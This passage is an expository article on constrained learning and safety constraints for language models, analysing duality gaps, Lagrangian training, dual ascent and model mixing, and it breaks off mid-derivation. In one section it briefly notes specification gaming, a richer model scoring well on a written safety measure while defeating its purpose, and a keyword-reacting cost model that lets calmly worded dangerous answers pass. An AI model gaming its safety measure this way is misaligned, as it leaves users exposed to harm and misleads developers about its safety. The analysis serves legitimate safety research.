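# Does greater model expressiveness make safety constraints easier to satisfy exactly?

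## What it means to satisfy a safety constraint exactly

In constrained learning, developers train a model to do a task well while keeping some other quantity, such as harm, unfairness or risk, within a stated limit. Ordinary training pursues a single score, but in constrained learning a model that exceeds the limit is not a solution, however well it scores. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) worked out conditions under which a model can learn to meet such limits from examples, whether they apply to an average or to each single case. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe applications that now include fairness limits across 100 subgroups and harm thresholds for language models.

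Developers rarely solve the constrained problem as stated, because doing so is too hard when the model is a neural network. They replace it with an easier problem, usually through several successive simplifications. A larger model might bring the easier problem closer to the original, depending on which simplification is considered and what "satisfied" means.

### The problem and its symbols

Take an assistant that should be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Its developers first train two scoring models. A reward model gives a number r(x, y) for how helpful the response y is to the prompt x. A cost model gives a number c(x, y) for how harmful it is, positive for unsafe responses and zero or less for safe ones. The assistant's own training problem, in the form that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified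 Policy Optimization*, take over from an earlier method called Safe RLHF, is then

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le 0.$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 𝔼 for the average over the prompts that users send and the responses that the model gives. (The full version has a further term that keeps the model close to the one it started from.) Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, write the general problem as a minimisation:

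$$P^\star=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \ell_0(f_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(f_\theta)\le 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The function f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and Θ is the set of values θ can take. The expected loss ℓ₀ measures how badly the model does its main task, on average over the data. Each ℓᵢ is an expected violation, which is the average of some unwanted quantity minus the amount the developers will tolerate, so zero means exactly at the limit. There are m such constraints, and P* is the lowest loss any model in the class can reach without breaking one. For the assistant, m is 1, ℓ₀ is the average reward with its sign reversed, and ℓ₁ is the average cost.

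A model is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint exactly, meaning that every ℓᵢ is at or below zero. The solution is the feasible model with the lowest loss. A model with a violation of 0.01 is only near-feasible, which is all that several theorems in this field guarantee.

There is no straightforward way to take an unsafe network and move it to the nearest feasible one. Developers therefore fold the constraint into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

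$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\ell_0(f_\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_1(f_\theta),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The weight λ is the *multiplier*. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower the Lagrangian and adjusting λ, which is raised if the model still breaks the limit and lowered if there is room to spare. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the best value of λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". In their version of the assistant problem, the average cost never rises as λ grows, and if the best λ is above zero, the average cost at that value exactly equals the limit. A smaller λ allows too much harm, and a larger one sacrifices helpfulness for more safety than the constraint requires.

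That result assumes the optimiser can choose any distribution over responses, which a network of fixed size cannot do. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong when the problem is not convex. The goal is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2. The best permitted point is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which is safer than necessary and has a loss of 1, so no weight gives π/6. The best lower bound from the Lagrangian is 0.5, and the difference between this and the true minimum of 0.87 is the *duality gap*, which theorems relate to the richness of the model class.

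### Four strengths of "satisfied"

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 prompts come from speakers of a common language and 100 from speakers of one that the training data barely covers. Each of the assistant's responses to the first group has a cost of −1, and each response to the second has a cost of +5. The average cost is (−900 + 500)/1,000 = −0.4. The constraint is satisfied exactly, with room to spare, even though every response to the second group is unsafe.

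Peng and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. They also produced it in a language model whose average cost was already below the threshold, though nearly half of its prompt-response pairs were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied that constraint. Penalizing each unsafe pair did reduce the number of unsafe pairs.

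Tightening the limit on the average may not fix the violations in the small group. In the example, if developers lowered the limit to −1, the model could meet it by answering the large group even more cautiously, at −2 each. The average would then be −1.3, with the small group still at +5. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar result for a small language model trained to rank search passages. Stricter average limits left the largest violations in place, and so did heavier fixed penalties. A single multiplier gives every prompt the same weight, whether the prompt is easy or hard. When every training example had its own constraint and multiplier, the mean constraint value among the worst 5% of test cases fell from 120 to 2.4. On a safety task, it fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

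With more than one constraint, every constraint can hold on average even if no single response satisfies them all. Suppose responses to one group of users have a harm cost of −3 and a privacy cost of +1, and responses to an equally large group have the reverse. Both averages are −1, so both constraints hold, but every response violates one of them. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general form.

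"Satisfied" can also mean satisfied *with high probability*, which covers two different guarantees. One is a chance constraint, where the probability is over prompts, so that at least 90% of them, say, must get a safe response. The assistant above meets this constraint. Hounie and colleagues object that it ignores the size of the violations in the remaining 10%. A chance constraint is also not always stricter than a constraint on the average cost. If one prompt in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of −1, then 99% of responses are safe, but the average cost is about 9.

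The other promise accounts for the chance that the data are unrepresentative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) describes a procedure that holds back part of the dataset, uses it to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost, and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". This controls the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is too high, but the constraint still applies only to the average. Tail constraints are stricter, though they still allow some violations. The method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and lets developers put extra weight on the worst outcomes, as a medical service might want.

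The third sense is satisfaction *with probability one*, or "almost everywhere", which means that the set of inputs on which the model breaks the constraint has probability zero under the data distribution. Boero and colleagues study this version. For language models, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves this kind of guarantee for a reformulated problem in which exhausting a safety budget carries a prohibitive penalty. The paper's practical system had measured safety rates of 91.04% on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3. The Alpaca-7B result shows how far an implementation can fall short of its theorem. Even the 100% rate doesn't establish satisfaction with probability one, because a run of 1,000 prompts without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

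The strongest version requires the constraint to hold on *every possible input*. Robust optimisation works this way. Engineers specify a set of conditions and require the constraint to hold for all of them, however unlikely. The difference from a probability-one guarantee matters most when someone is trying to break the system, because an attacker can type a string that no ordinary user would. Such a string may have zero probability under the data distribution, in which case a probability-one guarantee does not cover it.

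### Expressiveness and capability

*Expressiveness*, or capacity, is the range of functions a model class can represent. Elenter and colleagues measure it against an ideal class with no limit on size. Their constant ν, the parametrization gap, is the largest distance from any function in the ideal class to the nearest one the network can represent. A network with 10 hidden neurons has a much larger ν than one with 1,000, and enough neurons will bring ν below any positive number. Expressiveness also depends on architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that language models combining transformer and recurrent layers have advantages in expressiveness over models with only one of the two.

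*Capability* is what a trained model can do, and it can fall well short of expressiveness. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which the networks could learn when trained on it alone. The narrow networks used their neurons for the common and simple tasks and did badly on the rare and complex ones. Similarly, among language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned new tasks that were both rare and complex. If the hard cases for a safety constraint are also rare in the training data, which seems likely for many kinds of harm, a small model may break a constraint that it is expressive enough to satisfy.

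Most experiments on "bigger models" change both things at once. A standard scaling law, which Huang and colleagues use, gives the loss as

$$L(N,D)=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, L₀ the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Developers with a larger budget normally raise N and D together. They also change the later stages of training, and those matter: according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), base models with more training compute sometimes score below smaller ones, while the best results after post-training rise much more steadily with compute.

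Capability can also change without a change in size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed to match a given performance halves about every 3.3 months. Across 100 open-weight models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such gain for stored facts, although it confirmed one for reasoning benchmarks. So a large commercial model breaking fewer constraints than a small one is, by itself, weak evidence about expressiveness. A better experiment keeps the data and training recipe fixed and varies only the network's width. Even that would not fully isolate expressiveness, since extra width also makes rare tasks easier to learn.

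### From intention to trained model

Between what the developers want and the model they get lies a chain of substitutions. For the assistant it runs as follows.

1. The intended constraint is that the assistant should not help anyone do harm.
2. The written constraint is that the average output of the cost model must not exceed zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model in Safe RLHF for reacting to trigger keywords more than to meaning, so a calmly worded dangerous answer could count as safe.
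3. A surrogate replaces any rule that training cannot use directly. "At most 1% of responses may be harmful" is a count, which moves in jumps and gives no slope to follow, so developers substitute a smooth function.
4. A finite sample replaces the full distribution of prompts. Boero and colleagues point out that this relaxes a probability-one constraint, because it drops the requirement wherever no sample fell. In their example, θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any x that can occur. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the true answer is 0. With 99 samples the smallest is typically near 0.01, and a solver that picks that value will break the rule on about 1% of new draws.
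5. A limited model class replaces the set of all functions. The parametrization gap ν measures the loss.
6. The Lagrangian replaces the constrained problem.
7. The model that training returns replaces the true minimiser of the Lagrangian, which the optimiser may never reach.

Elenter and colleagues divide the errors of constrained learning into three kinds: estimation error from the finite sample, approximation error from the limited model class, and optimisation error from the algorithm. All three arise after someone has written the constraint and chosen a surrogate for it, so a model could have none of these errors and still do what its developers wanted to prevent.

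Greater expressiveness directly tightens the fifth link, because a richer class means a smaller ν, and the duality theorems extend part of that benefit to the sixth. Its effect on the other links is less clear, and it could loosen some of them. A network large enough to satisfy the constraint on every training prompt may still violate it on new ones. Adding parameters to the assistant does not fix a cost model that reacts to keywords. A wider range of behaviours may also include more ways to score well on the written measure while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

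## Why richer model classes shrink the duality gap

The minimum of the Lagrangian can never be higher than the best loss a feasible model can reach. Take any feasible model and any multiplier λ ≥ 0. The model's violation ℓ₁ is zero or negative, so adding λℓ₁ to its loss either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The *dual function* is the smallest Lagrangian value over the whole class,

$$d(\lambda)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}L(\theta,\lambda),$$

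so it is at or below P* for every λ. Its highest value, D*, is the best lower bound that the Lagrangian can give. *Weak duality* is the inequality D* ≤ P*, which holds for any model class and any losses, so the duality gap P* − D* is never negative.

Finding the best λ is easier than determining how far D* lies below P*. For each model, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and the minimum of straight lines is always concave, so every local maximum of d is a global maximum, no matter how irregular the network is.

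If P* and D* are equal, the duality gap is zero. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, reserve the term *strong duality* for problems in which some finite multiplier also attains D*. The gap can be zero without such a multiplier. For example, if we minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, only x = 0 is feasible, so P* is 0. The Lagrangian x + λx² has the minimum −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 only as λ grows without limit. D* is therefore also 0, but no finite multiplier attains it, so training would never converge to one.

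### How a gap arises

Each model in the class can be plotted as a point, with violation on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. Minimising the Lagrangian for a fixed λ amounts to raising a line of slope −λ from below until it first touches a point. The line can touch only the lower edge of the cloud of points, and it misses any dent in that edge. If the best feasible model lies in a dent, minimising the Lagrangian won't find it for any λ. In the cosine example from the previous section, the points form a quarter circle that bulges upward, which makes one large dent. The duality gap is the vertical distance between the arc and the chord beneath it at the violation limit.

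Dents cannot occur if the losses are convex and the model class is also convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of any two models in the class gives the output of a model in the class. Linear predictors form a convex class, but Boero and colleagues point out that neural networks and transformers typically do not. For example, one neuron can compute max(0, x) and another can compute max(0, −x). Their average is |x|/2, which is V-shaped, and no single neuron of this kind can compute it because a neuron's graph is always flat on one side.

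The average of two networks that each have one hidden layer of w neurons is a network with 2w neurons. The set of all such averages, of any number of models, is the *convex hull* of the class, and a wide network can come close to everything in it. For example, a function in the hull might average the outputs of a million neurons, each between −1 and 1. A network that averages 10,000 of those neurons, chosen at random, differs from that function by about 0.01 or less at a typical input, because the error of a sample mean falls with the square root of the sample size. Using 40,000 neurons would halve that difference.

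### A gap that can be computed exactly

We can see the effect of a finer model class in a problem where a single number t replaces the network. The problem is to minimise the loss t² subject to t ≥ 1/2. If t can be any number from 0 to 1, the minimum loss is 1/4, at t = 1/2. The Lagrangian is t² + λ(1/2 − t), which equals (t − 1/2)² + 1/4 when λ = 1. Its minimum is also 1/4, at the same t, so there is no duality gap.

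Now let t take only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1. If n is even, 1/2 is one of these values and nothing changes. If n is odd, 1/2 falls midway between two grid points, 1/2 − 1/(2n) and 1/2 + 1/(2n). Only the upper one is feasible, so

$$P^\star=\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2n}\right)^2=\tfrac14+\tfrac1{2n}+\tfrac1{4n^2}.$$

The best multiplier is still 1. At that multiplier, both neighbours minimise the Lagrangian, with value D* = 1/4 + 1/(4n²). The duality gap is exactly 1/(2n), and the lower neighbour violates the constraint by the same amount.

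| n | P* | D* | Gap | Violation by the worse minimiser at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4444 | 0.2778 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 |
| 9 | 0.3086 | 0.2531 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| 100 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.2550 | 0.2500 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

The gap shrinks towards zero along the odd grids but never reaches it. Moving from n = 100 to n = 101 makes the grid finer but creates a gap, because the new grid does not contain 1/2. When n goes from 3 to 9 to 27, each grid contains the previous one, and the gap falls by two-thirds at each step.

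The duality gap can grow even when the richer class contains the smaller one. If t = 2/3 is the only member of the class, the gap is zero, because λ = 0 gives the minimum of 4/9. Adding t = 1/3 leaves P* unchanged but lowers D* to 5/18, so the gap becomes 1/6. Containment does ensure that P* never rises. A wider network usually contains a narrower one of the same design, since setting the extra weights to zero recovers the narrower network, but a network with a different architecture may not contain it.

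### From the convex hull back to the network

The general theorems start from the assumption that the network class nearly fills its convex hull. In the form used by Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, for every function φ in the hull there must be parameters θ with

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\varphi(x)-f_\theta(x)|\le\nu.$$

The distance between the two functions is averaged over each data distribution in the problem. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* had used a stricter version, in which they differ by at most ν at every input.

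The proof begins with an ideal problem that has the same losses and constraints but allows any function in the hull. Its best value is P̃ and its dual value is D̃. The hull is convex by construction, so it contains the average of any two of its functions. If the losses are also convex, that average has a loss and a violation no higher than the averages of the two functions' losses and violations, so the lower edge of the chart is convex.

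The second step shows that P̃ = D̃. The ideal solution lies on the edge of a convex region, and through any such point there is a line with the whole region on one side. The slope of this line gives the multiplier. A vertical line would give no multiplier, but strict feasibility (Slater's condition) rules it out, because if some function satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the region extends to both sides of the vertical line through the limit.

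The last step is to restrict the class to real networks. Minimising the Lagrangian over fewer functions can only raise the result, so D̃ ≤ D*. It remains to show that P* is not much higher than P̃. Suppose the losses change by at most M for each unit of change in the model's output. Tighten every constraint in the ideal problem by Mν, solve it, and take the nearest network to the solution. Replacing the ideal function by that network raises each violation by at most Mν, which the tightening has already allowed for, so the network meets the original constraints. Its loss is at most Mν above that of the tightened solution. The tightening itself raised the best loss by at most Mν times the sum of the tightened problem's multipliers, λ̃₁ to λ̃ₘ. Adding the two costs gives the bound:

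$$0\le P^\star-D^\star\le M\nu\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde\lambda_i\right).$$

An earlier result in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) has the same right-hand side but compares D* with the ideal value P̃, which is smaller than D*. The network's dual value D* therefore lies between the value an unrestricted model could achieve and the value the network itself can achieve under the constraints.

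The grid example satisfies the assumptions for n ≥ 3, with t as the output of a model that ignores its input. The slope of t² is at most 2, so M = 2. Every point between 0 and 1 is within 1/(2n) of the grid, so ν = 1/(2n). Tightening by Mν moves the limit to 1/2 + 1/n, where the multiplier is 1 + 2/n. The bound is then 2/n + 2/n². This is 0.020 at n = 101, about four times the true gap, and also 0.020 at n = 100, where the gap is zero. The bound falls steadily as the class grows, but the gap can rise and fall below it.

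### What each factor contributes

The constant M depends on how developers write the loss. For a yes-or-no classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss, the slope is at most 1 if the model outputs a log-odds score. If the model outputs the probability p of the correct answer, the slope is 1/p, which is 1,000 when p is 0.001. A rule that counts violations has no finite M because it jumps from 0 to 1.

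Stricter constraints widen the duality gap because they have larger multipliers. A network that can only come within ν of the ideal solution has to aim inside the limit, and the multiplier measures how much each unit of that margin worsens the objective. The grid with n = 10 shows that this effect is not just a weakness of the proof. The gap is 0.015 for the constraint t ≥ 0.15 and 0.095 for t ≥ 0.95. Both cases use the same model class, with ν = 0.05, but the ideal multiplier rises from 0.3 to 1.9, and each gap is exactly the multiplier times ν.

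A constraint that would hold without being enforced has a multiplier of zero, which leaves only the ordinary approximation error Mν. Chamon and colleagues prove that the multipliers can sum to at most B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is the margin by which some model satisfies the tightened constraints. With losses between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, the sum could be as high as 100. If M = 1 and ν = 0.001, the bound then guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.1.

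Some multipliers are much smaller than this worst case. In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier under a limit on its loss when an attacker slightly alters the images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The experiment could not show whether this final value is close to the tightened problem's multiplier, but if it is, the factor in brackets would be at most 1.5.

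Developers also have to estimate all these averages from data. With N examples, the 2020 paper by Chamon and colleagues bounds the distance between the dual value computed from the sample and the ideal value P̃ by the same expression plus

$$V_N=2B\sqrt{\frac1N\left[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^{d_{VC}}}{\delta}\right]}.$$

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension d_VC measures the complexity of a class. For yes-or-no classifiers, it is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. V_N shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N) for a fixed class, but it grows as the class becomes more complex. With a million examples, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, a VC dimension of 1,000 gives V_N ≈ 0.24. A VC dimension of 100,000 gives V_N ≈ 2.4, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

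In the 2021 version by Chamon and colleagues, the multipliers also magnify the sampling error, so strict constraints need both a richer class and more data. If data are scarce, the paper suggests smaller models and looser constraints, both of which would generalise better. A constraint on a subgroup also has to be estimated from that subgroup's examples alone. In the two-language example of the previous section, a limit on the second group's harm would be estimated from a tenth of the data.

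The proof has to move from the convex hull to the network class before it moves from the data distribution to the sample. In the reverse order, the theorem would require the whole convex hull to be learnable from data, and the hull generally has infinite VC dimension even when the network class has finite VC dimension.

Rahimi and colleagues see a conflict between duality, which needs a large model class, and generalisation, which needs a small one. Using one fixed class for both, as earlier papers do, leaves an error of order Mν that no amount of data can remove. Rahimi and colleagues instead use kernel methods, which build functions as weighted sums of similarity scores. They state the problem over an unlimited kernel space but train within a bounded part of it, which they enlarge slowly as data accumulate, so the error in the optimal value tends to zero. They also prove that no single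 sample size suffices for every data distribution, so developers cannot know in advance how much data will be enough.

Of these papers, only *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2021) varies network size and sample size together to test the bound. In its experiment, small networks learned to predict the motion of a simulated object with friction, under a constraint on the error near the target position. The four networks each had two hidden layers, with 2 and 1 neurons in the smallest and 16 and 8 in the largest. The training sets ranged from 100 to 15,000 examples, with 15 random datasets for each size. As both networks and datasets grew, the final Lagrangian values clustered around 0.04, the best possible value given the noise in the data. With few examples, networks could overfit and reach values near zero, well below the true optimum. The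 smallest network had a median value of 0.21 with 10,000 examples.

This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak. The final Lagrangian only approximates the dual value, since training may not have reached the minimum, and Zhang and colleagues computed it on the training data. A poor result for the smallest network could be due to a training failure as easily as a large ν.

### How well the premises hold

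The loss only has to be convex in the model's output, not in its parameters, so the requirement is weaker than it might seem. Squared error and logarithmic loss both meet it. The average cost in the assistant problem also meets it if the output is the full distribution over responses, because the average is linear in the probabilities. Error rates, recall and many fairness measures do not meet it, and Rahimi and colleagues stress that no choice of model will make them convex.

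For non-convex losses, Chamon and colleagues splice functions instead of averaging them, using one function on some inputs and another on the rest. Suppose one function has a loss of 0.1 and a violation of 0.2, while another has a loss of 0.3 and a violation of −0.2. A theorem of Lyapunov's implies that the inputs can be divided so that the splice has a loss of exactly 0.2 and a violation of exactly 0, halfway between the two. Other divisions give every other weighted average of the two, so the achievable pairs of loss and violation form a convex set even though the losses are not convex.

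This argument has two conditions of its own. First, no single input may have positive probability. This suits continuous measurements but not text, because only countably many prompts are possible and some must therefore have positive probability. If each prompt is rare, the split can still come close to the desired mixture. Second, the ideal class must contain every splice. A class of continuous functions does not, because a splice can jump where one function takes over from the other. Rahimi and colleagues show that a class need not contain the splices if it comes arbitrarily close to every function in a space that contains them.

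Strict feasibility is easy to achieve for a single harm limit if refusals count as safe, since an assistant that refuses everything satisfies the limit by a wide margin. If there is also a limit on how often the assistant may refuse harmless requests, there may be no model that satisfies both strictly. The theorem requires a margin of more than Mν, so small models are the first to fail this condition. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of using a constant function to model a complicated system. The function may violate the constraints whatever its value, in which case the multiplier is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Greater expressiveness therefore helps both by lowering ν in the bound and by making the bound apply.

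*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies the theorem to transformers and suggests that developers can obtain strict feasibility by adjusting a design parameter or using a training method that relaxes the constraints. Neither helps much if the limit comes from a safety requirement that developers aren't free to change.

A harder problem is that nobody can measure ν for a real network, because it is a worst case over an infinite class of functions and measuring it would require finding the closest network to each one. Chamon and colleagues list ν, along with M and the sampling error, among the quantities that are often hard to estimate. According to *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, standard estimates of the multipliers often lead to bounds too loose to be informative. Zhang and colleagues call their own theorem mainly a statement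 that suitable values exist. The bound gives developers a reason to expect smaller gaps from larger models, but they cannot use it to certify that a particular language model has a gap below 0.01.

The papers argue that ν is small by citing universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any given continuous function as closely as desired. The transformer paper calls such a theorem "the core reason that zero duality gap holds", but for any fixed network with a positive ν, the bound shows only that the gap is small, not that it is zero.

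The duality bound also needs one network size that works for every function in the ideal class, whereas the approximation theorem only guarantees a large enough network for each function separately. If the class contains all continuous functions between −1 and 1, no fixed size is enough. For example, a network of the kind described above with one input and 100 neurons has a graph made of at most 101 straight pieces. On a sine wave with a million oscillations, it can do hardly better than output zero everywhere, which gives an average error of about 0.64. And if the output layer can multiply by any number, scaling up a function that the network cannot match exactly also scales up the error, so ν is infinite. The assumption becomes reasonable when the ideal class is bounded and its functions cannot change too fast. Zhang and colleagues accordingly assume a compact class, which is a condition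 of this type. That restriction may be harmless for the friction problem, but the ideal function for an assistant may need to change very sharply, because a small change in wording can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

Even a small ν only means that a good network exists. The bounds define D* through the exact minimum of the Lagrangian, which gradient descent may not find. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* deals with this by assuming an "oracle", a training procedure that comes within some ρ of the minimum for every multiplier. In the 2021 analysis by Chamon and colleagues, the final error in the estimate of P* is at most

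$$\rho+(2+\Delta)(M\nu+\bar\zeta),$$

where Δ is the largest sum of multipliers among the related problems and ζ̄ is the sampling error. Extra neurons lower ν, but the training error ρ is a separate term. It may fall with width if larger networks are easier to train, as the experiments of Huang and colleagues suggest for rare and complex tasks, but nothing in the duality theorems guarantees it.

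## Why a small duality gap can still leave the constraint violated

A small duality gap means that P* and D* are close, but the model a developer gets by minimising the Lagrangian can still violate the constraint. Suppose a class contains only two models. Model A has a loss of 0.100 and exceeds the harm limit by 0.2. Model B has a loss of 0.101 and stays 0.2 below the limit. Only B is feasible, so P* is 0.101. The two Lagrangians, 0.100 + 0.2λ and 0.101 − 0.2λ, are equal at λ = 0.0025, where both are 0.1005. This value is D*, so the duality gap is 0.0005. Since both models minimise the Lagrangian at that multiplier, an optimiser may return A, whose violation is 400 times the gap.

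Chamon and colleagues call this difficulty *primal recovery* and regard it as a fundamental limitation of duality. Their 2021 theorem on training gives an estimate of P* but does not show that the final model is even approximately feasible. With one constraint, at least one of the tied models must be feasible, as B is here, but training may not find it. With two constraints, all of the tied models may be infeasible. For example, if one model has violations of +1 and −1 and the other −1 and +1, their average meets both limits, but each model breaks one.

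A model that attains D* can still be infeasible, although Chamon and colleagues claimed in 2020 that any such model is feasible. They argued that if the model broke a limit, the multiplier could grow forever and D* would be infinite. But a different model can minimize the Lagrangian as the multiplier grows. In the example, B has the lower Lagrangian once λ passes 0.0025, so D* stays at 0.1005. The group's later papers do not repeat the 2020 claim.

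### Dual ascent

The standard way to find the multipliers is *dual ascent*:

1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Train the model to minimise the Lagrangian with the current multipliers.
3. Measure the violation ℓᵢ of each constraint.
4. Replace each λᵢ by max(0, λᵢ + ηℓᵢ), where η is a step size.
5. Return to step 2.

The violation is the slope of the Lagrangian in λ, so step 4 moves uphill on the concave dual function, and small steps bring the multipliers close to their best values. But training may never settle on one model. In the example with η = 0.01, training returns A at λ = 0 and λ = 0.002, then B at λ = 0.004. This lowers the multiplier to 0.002, where training returns A again, so the two models alternate forever. With η = 0.001, the multiplier moves only between 0.0024 and 0.0026, but the models still alternate.

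Elenter and colleagues observed similar swings in a network trained to predict who would reoffend, using COMPAS, a dataset that ProPublica compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each constraint limited how much the network's predictions could change, on average, if only a defendant's recorded gender or race changed. After the accuracy had settled, all but one of the constraints failed on 30–45% of iterations, and at least one failed on 85% of the iterations shown. If four constraints each failed independently 38% of the time, at least one would fail about as often.

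*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that a theorem may guarantee that each constraint nearly holds with high probability without guaranteeing that they all do at once. If ten constraints each nearly hold with 95% probability, the chance that all ten do could be as low as 50%.

Developers usually update the multipliers before training has converged, for example once per pass through the data. Chamon and colleagues note that their convergence guarantees then no longer apply, though they still saw good results. In their 2020 experiment, they trained a network with 256 hidden neurons to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with a limit on how much its predictions could depend on gender. It met the limit. Changing the recorded gender left 99.7% of test predictions the same, compared with about 96% for a network trained without the constraint. The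 constraint reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%.

### Mixing past models

The classical remedy for the swings is to save the model from every round and draw one at random for each prediction. This works because the multiplier keeps a running total of past violations. Each update adds at least ηℓᵢ to λᵢ, so after T rounds that start from zero,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_i(f_t)\le\frac{\lambda_i(T+1)}{\eta T}.$$

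If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example, drawing A and B equally often gives an average violation of zero and an average loss of 0.1005. That is lower than the loss of B, the only feasible model in the class.

If the model class were convex, developers could average the saved models into one. But averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their outputs, so developers have to keep the separate models and draw one at random for each decision. This takes storage and makes decisions harder to explain, and two identical loan applicants could get different answers. The guarantee also covers only the average over draws. In the example, half of all users would get a response from A.

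Mixing clearly helped in another experiment on COMPAS. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, trained a network with 201 hidden neurons to have equal recall for Black and white defendants, where recall is the share of actual reoffenders that the classifier flags. The two groups' recalls swung back and forth during training. The table compares the resulting classifiers, with differences in percentage points.

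| Classifier | Training recall, Black / white (%) | Training difference | Test difference | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 59.07 / 39.62 | 19.45 | 21.13 | 65.60 |
| Last model | 71.67 / 45.96 | 25.71 | 29.25 | 67.17 |
| Model with the lowest loss | 61.51 / 53.68 | 7.83 | 15.13 | 66.73 |
| Random draw from all saved models | 49.86 / 51.97 | 2.11 | 5.27 | 63.44 |
| Random draw from two models | 55.60 / 55.40 | 0.20 | 7.40 | 65.98 |

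The last model alone had less equal recall than a classifier trained without the constraint. The mixture of two models nearly equalised recall on the training data, though less so on the test data. Chen and colleagues found those two models with a procedure that needs at most one more model than there are constraints, which removes most of the storage needed. The procedure doesn't remove the randomness, which they acknowledge conflicts with the principle of treating similar individuals alike.

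They also proved that greater width helps such a mixture. For a network with one hidden layer of w neurons, the mixture's violation is at most a constant times

$$\frac{D^{3/2}}{\sqrt T}+\frac{D^2}{\kappa}+\frac{D^{5/2}}{w^{1/4}}.$$

D limits how far the weights can move from their random starting values, and κ caps the multipliers. If the weights stay close to where they started, a very wide network is almost linear in them, which makes training almost convex, so the theorem doesn't have to assume that each round finds the minimum. The last term shrinks with width, but dividing it by ten takes 10,000 times as many neurons. The middle term doesn't depend on width, so the bound stays above zero even for an infinitely wide network, unless κ is infinite. Raising κ also worsens the bound on the loss. In the COMPAS experiment, D was 10 and κ was 1, which makes the middle term 100. Recalls can't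 differ by more than 1, so the bound gives little information about that result unless the hidden constant is very small.

### A bound on the violation of a single model

To avoid mixing, developers need some assurance that models with nearly equal Lagrangians also have similar violations. Elenter and colleagues prove this for rich model classes. Let φ* be the best feasible function in the ideal class, and let f be any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the network's best multipliers λ*. Then

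$$\max_i\,|\ell_i(f)-\ell_i(\varphi^\star)|\le C\sqrt{\nu},$$

$$C=M\left[1+\frac{M\beta}{\sigma\mu}(1+\Delta)\right]\sqrt{\frac{2mM}{\mu}\Big(1+\sum_i\lambda_i^\star\Big)}.$$

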